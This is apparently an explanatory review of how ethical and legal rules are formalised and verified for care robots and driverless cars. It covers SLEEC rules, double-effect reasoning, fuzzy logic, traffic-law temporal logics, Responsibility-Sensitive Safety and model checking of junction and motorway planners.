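In the first two rescues, the simulator misjudged how long the walk would take, and the robot approached the person from the side. In the last rescue, the tie-break led the robot to choose a point where it could wait longer, and it stood directly on the person's path. The proof could not have revealed this difference, because it covers how the program compares predictions, not whether they are accurate.

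The researchers report one representative trial of each experiment, so the trials show that the governor can work but not how often it does. The stand-in also made the task easy by walking in a straight line at 2 centimetres a second, half the robot's speed, and stopping whenever the robot came within half a metre. A healthy adult walks more than 50 times as fast and may go around the robot instead of stopping.

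The governor also treats people as if they do not know which objects are dangerous. Someone with dementia may not know, but a resident who has used her own stairs for 40 years does. Since the first law outranks the second, the robot would block her way even if she told it to move. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can predict a collision but not a loss of autonomy. They suggest that a robot may first have to find out what the person knows and wants. For example, a home robot could check that a smoker understands the risks and then leave him alone.

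### Reasoning by an ethical theory

Designers can give the machine a theory from moral philosophy instead of having it rank a few concerns. The HERA system does this, and Juno is a version of HERA built in the same framework as AJPF so that researchers can verify its reasoning. Juno supports several theories. The smart home that failed to evacuate during a fire at night was a Juno program that used the principle of double effect.

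Its model consists of actions, consequences and the links between them. Dennis and Fisher give these links in a simplified version, where := means "is true exactly when":

- *lights on* := *turn on lights*
- *people can see* := *lights on* ∨ *daylight*
- *people leave* := *attempt evacuation* ∧ *people can see*
- *people safe* := *people leave* ∨ ¬*danger*

Each consequence can also have a utility. Having the lights on is worth −1 and people being safe is worth 10. The designers list the intended consequences of each action. Turning on the lights is intended to result in the lights being on, and attempting an evacuation is intended to result in people leaving. The home may take an action only if the action meets all five conditions in the table below. The results are for a fire at night, and consequences without a listed utility count as 0.

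| Condition | Lights only | Evacuation only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself has no negative value | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| 3. At least one intended consequence is good | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| 5. The total value is positive | fails (−1) | fails (0) | holds (10 − 1 = 9) | fails (0) |

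Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, because people cannot reach safety unless the lights are on. But on these figures, turning on the lights and evacuating also fails conditions 2 and 3. It fails condition 2 because the designers listed the lights being on as an intended consequence and gave it a value of −1. It fails condition 3 because they gave the value of 10 to people being safe, but the intention they listed is only that people leave, which is worth 0. The theory also forbids doing nothing, so the home has no permissible option.

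Dennis and Fisher propose making resource use a further consequence of the lights being on, which fixes conditions 2 and 4. Condition 3 still fails, and would also fail in daylight, when nobody needs the lights. To meet condition 3, the designers would also have to list people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation, or assign a positive value to people leaving. The full model may already include one of these changes, since the published one is simplified.

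Stakeholder sign-off would probably also have missed the faults under conditions 2 and 3, since it seems obvious that people turn on lights to have them on and evacuate a house so that everyone leaves. Stakeholders can more easily judge what the home does in a particular situation. A checker can run the model through fires by day and by night, show stakeholders any case where people remain inside, and repeat the test after every repair.

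### Enforcing written rules on a running robot

De Sanctis and colleagues kept the written SLEEC rules but had the system decide, while running, which response applies. Their method, SLEEC@run.time, adds a separate enforcement program to the robot. A monitor turns sensor readings into facts that the rules mention. For example, a temperature of at least 26 °C means the room is too warm. The enforcer then works out which obligations apply, and an executor turns them into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

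The enforcer runs the rules as an *abstract state machine*, a formal model that updates its data whenever stated conditions hold. Engineers can test this model before using it, for instance to check that it never requires the robot to open and close the door at the same time. They can also replace the rules while the robot is running, without changing its main program. A rehabilitation centre could therefore adapt the rules to a new patient.

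The researchers tested the method with their nine rules for the rehabilitation robot. They first interviewed four experts, who found the rules generally clear and correct but suggested changes. One expert contributed a rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of being tired. In the final version, this rule does not apply if the patient prefers to exercise in silence. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data when the patient has not consented. One considered this a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The researchers adopted the legal explanation.

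All four experts were researchers in computing or related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, and the team recruited them for convenience. They were well qualified to find a badly formed rule, but a nurse or a patient would be better placed to say whether a tired person wants encouragement from a robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues then generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions, and used the rules to work out the correct obligation for each. The enforcer gave the expected answer every time. The delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a robot that greets patients, serves meals or calls a nurse.

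The researchers generated 110 artificial rulesets to see how the delay grows, each with 10 to 60 rules and up to 20 clauses per rule. The model's running time grew roughly as *n*^2.07, where *n* is the total number of clauses, so doubling the number of clauses multiplies the time by about four. This is unlikely to cause trouble soon, since the model took about 15 milliseconds to run for an artificial ruleset about the size of a published one for cars, with 39 rules.

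The researchers mocked the robot's perception, which limits what the perfect score shows. A test program on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, gave the monitor conditions such as the patient being asleep or distressed. One of the rules depends on whether a patient is in REM sleep, and others depend on whether she cares about privacy or has physical problems caused by the exercises. A robot that had to judge these conditions itself would sometimes get them wrong, and the enforcer would then carry out a response meant for a different situation. The test program also simulated the robot's actions, so the tests did not show whether a robot could complete them.

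The tests also cover only a sample of cases, so they are not a proof. The rules mention more than 20 yes-or-no conditions, which have over a million combinations. The researchers' own reading of exceptions also determines the expected answers, so the robot would pass a test if it reminded an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat but did not alert a nurse.

The team also demonstrated one exercise rule on ARI, a full-size humanoid robot. The robot responded correctly, but the prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest the rule requires between exercises.

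### Learning from ethicists

The designs described so far depend on people writing down priorities, utilities or rules. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson instead asked ethicists to judge example cases, and had a program called GenEth learn a general principle from their answers. GenEth describes each possible action by scores for ethical features, such as preventing harm or respecting autonomy. To compare two actions, it subtracts one action's scores from the other's and finds where the result falls on a map, where each region favours one of the actions. For example, the map may favour an action that protects privacy much better over one that is slightly safer for the patient.

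The Andersons applied this to eldercare using a simulator for NAO robots. The robot repeatedly chose among six actions, including recharging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer of a problem. The features included keeping commitments, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility.

GenEth has an advantage over most machine learning because it can explain a choice by showing how the actions compared on each feature and which part of the principle applied. The principle can also be checked formally. Dennis and Fisher argue that existing verification methods can handle learned ethics if the system ends up with explicit rules, but that purely learned behaviour is as hard to verify as other machine learning. They also suggest that a system that adapts to its users could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise an alarm if it had learned a preference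 that conflicts with ordinary ethics.

The Andersons proposed a different test, in which an ethicist faces the same dilemmas as the machine. The machine passes if enough of their answers match. The test validates the principle only for the dilemmas it includes and the ethicists who take part.

### Graded judgements about a refusal

Many important facts in care are matters of degree. A patient may be fairly ill or slightly confused, but a yes-or-no condition has to draw a line somewhere. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In its example, a competent adult patient refuses her medicine, and a care robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now.

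The system rates the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and converts each rating into degrees of low, medium and high, or good, average and bad. Hand-written rules then use these degrees to give the risk of physical harm.

| Severity | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low risk | low risk | low risk |
| Medium | low risk | medium risk | high risk |
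| High | medium risk | high risk | high risk |

The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again at once if it is high. Each rule has a certainty between 0 and 1. The degree of truth of a rule's conclusion is the smallest degree of truth among its conditions, multiplied by this certainty.

To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi turn them into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places. The places stand for statements such as "the risk is high", and each rule moves tokens from its conditions to its conclusion. They follow every possible movement to look for four faults: rules that lead nowhere or can never apply, rules that contradict one another, rules that form a loop, and redundant rules. The 12 rules in the example had none. This check treats every statement as either true or false, so it does not test degrees of truth.

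Dyoub and Lisi then compared the model with a reference version prepared with domain experts, and found a serious omission. The model did not consider the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Its rules let the robot accept a refusal whenever the risk is low, whereas the experts' rules also require the long-term consequences to be minor, and otherwise have the robot try again later. The original rules had no structural faults, but they would have let the robot give up too soon.

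After adding the missing factor, the researchers ran two test cases. In one, the statement "the illness is severe" was true to degree 0.9 and "the mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8. The rule for high risk has a certainty of 0.9, so the result was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the 0.70 that the experts required.

The other patient was moderately ill and in good mental condition, with moderate long-term consequences. The experts expected "try again later" to be true to a degree above 0.70. Dyoub and Lisi obtained 0.64, so the test failed. By their own formula, they should also have multiplied 0.64 by the final rule's certainty of 0.80, which gives 0.512.

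The model points to the action the experts wanted, but its conclusion is too weak to pass. To pass, the product of the two rules' certainties would have to exceed 0.70/0.8 = 0.875. The designers could raise both certainties from 0.80 to 0.95, but it is hard to say what evidence would justify the higher figure. So far the researchers have implemented only the part that calculates risk, and no patient has used the system. The rules also set no limit on how many times the robot may ask again, although the patient in the example is competent to refuse.

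## Writing traffic law and the duty of care as formulas

Designers of driverless cars, unlike designers of care robots, have a detailed written code with the force of law, but it was written for human drivers. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, explain that drafters use terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" so that a rule can fit many circumstances. A driver interprets such a term on the spot, and a court may later disagree, whereas a driverless car's software needs a definition, often a number, before the car sets off.

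Other parts of the law are easier to formalise. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) points out that people must be able to apply traffic rules reliably, so the rules depend on how roads and vehicles are arranged rather than on exact comparisons of speed. Facts like "the other car is on the main road" are either true or false, which suits a model checker.

The law also changes with place and time. According to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), requirements can differ between cities in one country, revisions take effect on set dates, and a single left turn may fall under the rules on signals, road markings and right of way at once. Some official rules are only advice, and translating every rule as "the car always does this" would lose the difference between advice and requirements. Collenette and Dennis (2022) formalised the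 UK's rules of the road in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* and labelled each resulting action as required or recommended.

### From a solid white line to a formula

Zin and colleagues worked with 20 rules drawn from German court decisions about the solid white line. One of them forbids a driver on a road with such a line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. A first translation into temporal logic might be

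G((*overtaking* ∧ *solid line*) → ¬*in oncoming lane*).

The other court rules show how much this formula leaves open.

| Question | What the German rules say | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which line? | Drivers may cross a line that marks the edge of the carriageway | Engineers: how the car tells the two kinds of line apart |
| Which part of the vehicle counts? | Neither body nor cargo may project over the centre line, with a narrow exception for properly stowed cargo | Engineers: how much margin to leave for sensor error |
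| What if the car began to overtake before the line started? | The driver must break off if continuing would require the other lane | A regulator or court: how quickly |
| When may a driver cross? | "Only in exceptional cases", which do not include passing a car that is waiting to turn left | Legislators or courts: which cases qualify |

The third row exposes a fault in the formula. A car that is already in the oncoming lane when the line starts breaks the rule at once, whatever it does next. Banning every crossing of the line would be worse, because the car has to cross it to get back. Two formulas avoid this:

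G((*solid centre line* ∧ ¬*exception*) → ¬*leaves own lane*)

G((*solid centre line* ∧ ¬*exception* ∧ *over line*) → F≤*d* ¬*over line*)

The operator F≤*d* means "within *d* seconds". Together, the formulas forbid the car to leave its lane and give a car that is already over the line *d* seconds to return. If *d* is very short, the car may have to swerve. If *d* is long, the car could satisfy the formulas by accelerating and finishing overtaking, although the German rule requires it to abandon the attempt. The designers would then need a further condition forbidding the car to pull ahead of the vehicle it was overtaking.

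What counts as an *exception* also differs between countries. A British definition would include the Highway Code's exception for overtaking a bicycle. The formulas could stay the same while the definition changes from country to country, so whoever writes the definition decides which exceptions the car treats as legal.

### What each language can express

The deadline *d* requires more than ordinary linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events but not how long they take. Researchers have used several richer languages for traffic rules.

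| Language | What it adds | A rule it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Order of events | At a red light, the car eventually stops before the junction | No durations in seconds |
| Metric temporal logic | Deadlines | The car returns to its lane within *d* seconds | Someone must first reduce distances to yes-or-no facts |
| Signal temporal logic | Measured quantities and margins | The gap never falls below a set distance | Someone must still choose the distance |
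| Spatial logics | Relative positions | The car does not move left if another car is there | Often no exact speeds or distances |

Esterle and colleagues used linear temporal logic for a set of dual carriageway rules. Maierhofer and others used metric temporal logic for German motorway rules and later for right of way at urban junctions, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025).

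Signal temporal logic can measure how well a car complied with a rule. Suppose the car must always stay at least 40 metres behind the car in front. If the smallest gap during a drive is 43 metres, the car satisfies the rule with a margin of 3 metres. If the smallest gap is 38 metres, the margin is −2 metres. Manas and colleagues consider this useful for terms such as "sufficient" distance. But the margin depends on a threshold that someone has already chosen, so it will be misleading, however precise, if 40 metres is the wrong interpretation of "sufficient".

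For positions, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, divide a motorway into a grid of cells. Their operators look at the cells in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of a vehicle, and @ shifts the viewpoint to a named vehicle. With SV for the car itself and POV for another vehicle, overtaking becomes

@SV ⟨Front⟩ POV ∧ F @SV ⟨Back⟩ POV.

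The formula for overtaking means that the other vehicle is somewhere ahead in the same lane now and will later be somewhere behind in the same lane. The formula itself defines the term, whereas in plain temporal logic a designer would have to introduce *overtaking* as a single fact and rely on another program to detect it correctly. The researchers tested their model checker on overtaking, safe following and similar scenarios. The grid has no exact distances, so the logic cannot express a 40-metre gap unless the designer makes the cells stand for metres.

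Many traffic rules involve both position and time. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) handles these separately, with a spatial logic for the road layout and timed automata (state machines with clocks) for the sequence of actions. Running the automata for several rules in parallel could reveal conflicts between the rules. Deciding which rule takes priority requires a ranking, such as the "rulebook" that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

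### Having a language model translate the law

Experts have to repeat much of this work whenever the law changes, so researchers have tried to automate it with large language models. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate the 20 white-line rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They compared three methods and judged every translation by hand.

| Input to the model | Correct | Error rate |
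|---|---|---|
| The rule in ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| The rule in simplified, more regular English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| The rule in ordinary English, with instructions to identify the roles, describe the scene and map both to logic | 15 of 20 | 25% |

The instructions helped on four rules that the model had got wrong when working from ordinary English with examples, but hurt on one that it had got right. With so few rules, the difference could be due to chance.

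All three methods failed on the same three rules. The first bans drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model's translations left out the link between the narrow lane and the ban. Under the second rule, crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking. The third allows a pedestrian to trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. Comparing the outputs of several methods would therefore expose some errors, but an expert still has to read the translations that agree.

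The model also copied vague conditions such as "safe distance" into the code without giving a number, so the code had the right form but a car could not run it. For a rule like "stop until the light turns green", the model tended to write a permanent ban, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.

GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that, without extra training, only large cloud models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached usable accuracy. It tested them on instructions to machines, which are usually much simpler than a court's reading of a statute.

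A system also needs a way to determine which situations each rule applies to. Jian and colleagues split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, match each one to road situations such as a junction or a work zone. Without further training, the model found 96 per cent of the correct matches, but only 19 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. It often linked provisions that mentioned traffic lights to junctions, even when the provisions were not about junctions. After the researchers trained a short prompt for each type of situation, the model still found 95 per cent of the correct matches, and 76 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct.

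They also report that their method derived requirements more accurately than another method, by 36.9 per cent for duties and 38.2 per cent for prohibitions. The accuracy scores measure how closely a requirement's wording resembles a reference text, so a requirement that omits a crucial exception can still score well.

Another approach is to have the program request help when it is uncertain. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) lets a user set a target success rate for translating robot instructions into linear temporal logic. For targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent, it achieved 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 per cent, and requested help in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The test instructions came from the same collection as the examples used to calibrate the system. For the guarantee to carry over to a traffic code, experts would first have to produce agreed translations of legal rules on which to calibrate the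 system.

### A formal duty of care

Even a perfect translation of the traffic code would omit the duty of care that tort law imposes on every driver. People must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and courts gradually work out what counts as reasonable. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a mathematical version of this duty called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

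RSS aims to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash, because no car can avoid every crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway, for example, cannot prevent one of them from driving into it. RSS starts from five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way but do not take it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

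To formalise the rule about hitting someone from behind, RSS considers the worst case that a following driver should reasonably expect. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating in the meantime. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₓ²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₓ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the gentlest braking that the rule allows it afterwards, and *B* is the hardest braking it must expect from the front car.

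Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres before it responds, by which time its speed has risen to 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres,

or about two seconds of driving. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

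| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m |
| Rear car must brake at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

If the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a "proper response", in which the rear car accelerates by no more than *a* until the response time is over, then brakes by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and each proper response brings it back to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine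 discrete decisions with continuous motion.

The proof assumes that the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than *B*. Suppose the rule sets *B* at 8, but the front car brakes at 10. A following car that keeps exactly 40.4 metres away and does only what the rule requires could hit it at about 6 m/s without breaking the rule. Whoever sets *B* therefore decides which crashes a careful driver does not have to prevent. A higher value protects more people but requires larger gaps, and very large gaps would obstruct traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, and that they could differ for human drivers, for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads.

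RSS also divides responsibility unequally when cars meet head-on, as they may during overtaking. It assumes that the car on the wrong side will brake harder than the car in its proper lane. With the earlier values for ρ and *a*, if both cars travel at 20 m/s and the rule requires braking of 4 m/s² from the overtaking car but only 3 m/s² from the other, the safe gap is about 149 metres. Both cars may have equally good brakes, so the difference mainly reflects the view that a driver who enters someone else's lane should bear more of the burden.

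### Why obligations may need their own logic

The formulas above state what a car always does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, argue that such formulas cannot fully represent what a car *ought* to do. If G φ is true, then φ is true now. But "the car ought to stay in its lane" can be true while the car is in the wrong lane. If "ought" meant "always", this rule would contradict the fact that the car is in the wrong lane. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the formulas could not be used to work out sensibly what a car should do after breaking a rule.

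Engineers can partly avoid this problem by treating a temporal formula as a test that a car passes or fails. They can also write separate formulas for what a car must do after a violation, like the one that gives it *d* seconds to return to its lane. Deontic logic is more useful when they want to derive further obligations from a set of rules, or to distinguish a duty from a permission.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. In this logic, the future branches whenever an agent makes a choice, and each complete future has a numerical value. An action is *optimal* if no other available action is better whatever everyone else does. A car ought to ensure *A*, written here as O[*A*], if every optimal action guarantees *A*. It is permitted to ensure *A* if it has no obligation to ensure the opposite.

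The formalisation covers three of the five RSS rules and omits the other two, on limited visibility and avoiding accidents, as too vague. It adds a permission to change lanes without waiting for a perfect gap, based on the RSS paper's warning against overcautious driving.

The rule on right of way shows how a plausible formula can go wrong. Their first version was, in simplified form,

O[¬(*proceeds* ∧ ¬*everyone gives way*)].

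The car must therefore ensure that it does not proceed or that everyone gives way. Now suppose the car skids on a wet road and cannot stop. Since it will proceed whatever it does, the formula implies that it ought to make everyone else give way, which it has no power to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced the formula with

O[G(¬*granted* → ¬*proceeds*)],

where *granted* means that the car has been given the right of way. But "if not granted, then does not proceed" is equivalent to "granted or does not proceed". The skidding car would then have an obligation to ensure that it has the right of way, so the problem seems to remain. For rear-end collisions, they also offer a weaker obligation, under which a car must not *deliberately* ensure a crash that it could have avoided. The same wording would probably work better here, since a car that cannot stop is not deliberately taking the right of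 way.

Formalising RSS also led Shea-Blymyer and Abbas to a broader objection. RSS has a car calculate its proper response to each other vehicle separately and then obey the strictest result. This keeps the calculation fast, but it ignores collisions between two other vehicles. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly for no reason, the driver behind does the same, and a third car crashes into the second. In Horty's logic, deliberately not refraining from an act is equivalent to doing it. They conclude that RSS in effect allows a car to facilitate such a crash, because it allows the car not to refrain from doing so.

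This objection applies to the formalised part of RSS. The rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another does not specify whose accident. Read broadly, it could forbid the needless braking. A regulator adopting RSS would have to decide how broadly to read the rule, because the calculations for separate pairs of vehicles do not cover that question.

### Checking whether a controller has an obligation

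Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a Python model checker for these formulas, using the existing checker nuXmv. It tests whether the values in a car's controller give the car a particular obligation, not whether the car meets it.

For each available action, the checker computes the best and worst values that could follow. It discards an action if its best value is lower than another action's worst. An obligation holds only if every remaining action guarantees the required result. Suppose a merging car can yield, with values from 8 to 10, or refuse to yield, with values from 2 to 12. The ranges overlap, so neither action is discarded. Because refusing is still an option and may lead to a crash, the car has no obligation to avoid one. If the designers raise the values for yielding to between 13 and 15, refusing is discarded and the car is obliged to avoid a crash.

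The researchers tried the checker on a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. The obligation never to collide failed in every state except one in which the car had abandoned its attempt to enter. This was expected, because no action by the car can guarantee that another driver won't run into it.

They then modified the model to include another car that usually avoids collisions. The merging car had an obligation not to collide at the next step when yielding was given a high value. When not yielding was given a high value instead, the car lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively. They also considered an ambulance that might need to leave the motorway early. The original controller permitted this, but a version that rewarded cautious cruising did not.

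A designer could use these results to see what a set of numerical weights means in practice. But the obligations come from the weights, so a car whose designers put speed before caution may have no obligation to yield. A lawyer or regulator still has to compare the controller's obligations with the ones the car ought to have. Whether the car's behaviour fulfils them is a separate question.

### Norms that traffic law leaves out

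A car can obey the traffic code and keep a safe distance while treating its passengers badly. Designers can address this with SLEEC rules, as they do for care robots. One published set for a car, Autocar, has 39 rules. De Sanctis and colleagues extend the rule language with a *scope*, which limits a rule to a setting such as a hospital or night-time operation. For a car, a scope could separate rules for motorways from rules for residential streets.

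Suppose designers write a rule for a passenger who suddenly becomes ill:

when *PassengerUnwell* then *StopCar* within 1 minute, unless not *passengerAssents*.

Like the care robot's original rule about a fall, this one fails a person who is unconscious. It can also conflict with one of the German traffic rules, which forbids stopping where less than three metres would remain between the car and a solid white line. On a long narrow road, the car might be unable to obey both. Checking the SLEEC rules alone would miss this conflict, so the designers would have to include the relevant traffic laws in the same ruleset.

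## Verifying a driverless car's decisions

Engineers can check a driverless car's decisions against written rules while developing its software, or the check can run on the road just before each manoeuvre. Checks during development cover many situations at once but depend on a simplified model of traffic, whereas a check on the road starts from the actual traffic but covers only the next few seconds. Most of the properties that researchers have proved so far are about preventing collisions, and only a few are about protecting people in other ways.

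### A car agent at a road junction

*A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) uses three rules on junctions from the UK Highway Code as it then stood. Under Rule 170, drivers should watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross a road the driver is turning into, and wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign, and Rule 172 requires them to give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge across broken white lines.

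The researchers wrote the car's decision-maker as a BDI agent in Gwendolen, the language used for the unmanned aircraft. Its plans take it through these steps:

1. On reaching the junction, it checks the sign. A stop sign gives it the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171, and a give-way sign the goal of entering under rules 170 and 172.
2. It looks for road users. If it finds one, it waits and looks again.
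3. When nobody is crossing, it looks for a safe gap, and keeps looking until there is one.
4. It enters the junction.

Because each sign leads to a different goal, the agent's record shows which rules it was following, which could help someone investigating a crash.

Alves and colleagues checked the design and the program separately, and call this double-level model checking. For the design, they built five timed automata in the model checker Uppaal. One represents the agent, one the junction, and the others a road user, the sign and the gap in traffic. They checked 18 properties, none of which took more than 0.01 seconds. The most important was

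G(*road user crossing* → ¬*car has entered*),

which they checked with one, two and three road users.

They then ran AJPF on the agent program itself, in a junction of nine positions where signs, road users and gaps appear at random. All 12 properties held, including that the agent enters the junction only if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. Each check explored 703 states and took 6 to 10 seconds.

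Some of these results are weaker than they seem. The property about road users crossing holds in the model because nobody there starts to cross once the car has permission to enter. No real car could guarantee it, since a pedestrian may step out after the car has entered. Four of the Uppaal properties concern timing, for example that the car spends no more than three time units watching for road users. The researchers chose these limits, which are not in the Highway Code, and the checks confirm that the design keeps to them. The agent program has no clocks, so the timing results do not apply to it.

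Two of the AJPF properties were meant to show that the agent adopts the right goal for each sign. The first, in simplified form, is

(B *sign* ∧ B *stopped*) → G *goal: enter under rules 170 and 171*.

As printed, this formula has no G in front, so it tests its condition only at the start of a run. The agent has not stopped by then, so the formula is true whatever the agent does later. Adding a G would make it false, because the agent also records that it has stopped at a give-way sign, where it adopts the other goal. A formula closer to the stated aim would be

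G(B *stop sign* → F *goal: enter under rules 170 and 171*).

The properties about people crossing concern ethics as well as safety, because a car that makes a pedestrian jump back has avoided a collision but has not given way. But the model treats all road users alike, so the agent gives a child on foot no more room than a lorry. The model also cannot represent someone waiting at the kerb, so a rule to protect them would require adding a new fact to it.

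The junction agent does not control speed or steering. It treats *safe gap* as either true or false, so another part of the car has to decide whether a gap of, say, four seconds is safe. This method therefore suits the part of a car that applies explicit rules to yes-or-no facts, when its designers want to know whether it applies the right rule. In an earlier version, described in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher used *safe gap* for any situation that calls for extra care.

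A verified property can also be ethically wrong. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, verified that a simulated taxi facing an unavoidable collision picks the obstacle that will cause the least damage to the taxi. By that standard, hitting a cyclist could be better than hitting a wall, so the taxi could meet its specification by moving the risk from its owner's property to another person. Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a later taxi that does not choose between obstacles. It hands control to a human driver if one is ready to take over, and otherwise sounds an alarm and brakes.

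### A motorway planner at Bosch and Cariad

Commercial driving software is much larger than these agents and changes constantly. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) reports on a planner that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing for motorway driving. The planner decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes. The researchers checked the part that decides whether to move to a faster lane. That part has more than 1,000 lines of C++ code.

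They built tools that translate the planner's code automatically after each revision, as others had done for the Care-O-bot's rules. The tools combine the translated planner with a model of traffic and pass both to the model checker nuXmv. If nuXmv finds a crash, the tools turn the counterexample into pictures of the traffic and a scenario that engineers can replay in a simulator.

The traffic model has three straight lanes in one direction and moves in steps of one second. At each step, every other car chooses a whole-number acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s². It may also change lanes, taking a varying amount of time, or abandon the change halfway. The researchers excluded only traffic in which the planner's car could not avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The model assumes that the planner's car perceives everything correctly and that its controls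 respond exactly.

The main property was

G ¬*blamable crash*,

where a blamable crash is one in which the planner's car hits a car in front. It failed in two ways.

In the first, the planner's car follows another car, and a third car further ahead brakes hard. The middle car swerves into the next lane and speeds up. The planner tracks only the nearest car in each lane, so it registers the middle car pulling away and accelerates into the braking car. Tracking two cars ahead, or any other fixed number, would not solve the problem, because all of them might move aside to reveal a stationary car. The planner has to keep a distance that allows for this.

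In the second fault, two cars move into the middle lane from opposite sides. The planner checks only neighbouring lanes. It finds the middle lane free, and the car signals for two seconds and moves across while a car from the far lane does the same.

Simulations with the full driving software confirmed both faults. König and colleagues say that ordinary testing could have found them too, but with considerably more effort. Because the companies' code is confidential, the researchers also published a simplified planner of about 100 lines with the same faults. They then repaired this planner, and nuXmv proved that the repaired version never causes a blamable crash in the model. They did not report such a proof for the real planner, and they say it is unclear what a proof about the model would mean for a car on the road.

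"Blamable" expresses a judgement about responsibility, as the rules of RSS do, but it covers only part of what a driver owes to others. If the car cuts in so sharply that the driver behind cannot stop in time, the car behind hits the planner's car, and the property still holds. A planner could therefore pass by making other drivers brake for it. To rule this out, one could add

G(*changes lane* → ¬*car behind must brake hard*),

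with an agreed figure for "hard". Motorway traffic contains no pedestrians, so the study did not test whether the planner gives way to them.

The method works best for finding faults during development, because engineers can check each counterexample in a simulator and discard any that result from an unrealistic model. It requires code that a tool can translate. König and colleagues consider the method currently infeasible for planners based on deep neural networks.

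### Checking a lane change on the road

A car can also check a manoeuvre just before carrying it out. It computes its *reachable set*, which is every position it could reach at each moment of the manoeuvre, and removes the positions that other road users might occupy at the same moment. If no positions remain at some moment, the car rejects the manoeuvre.

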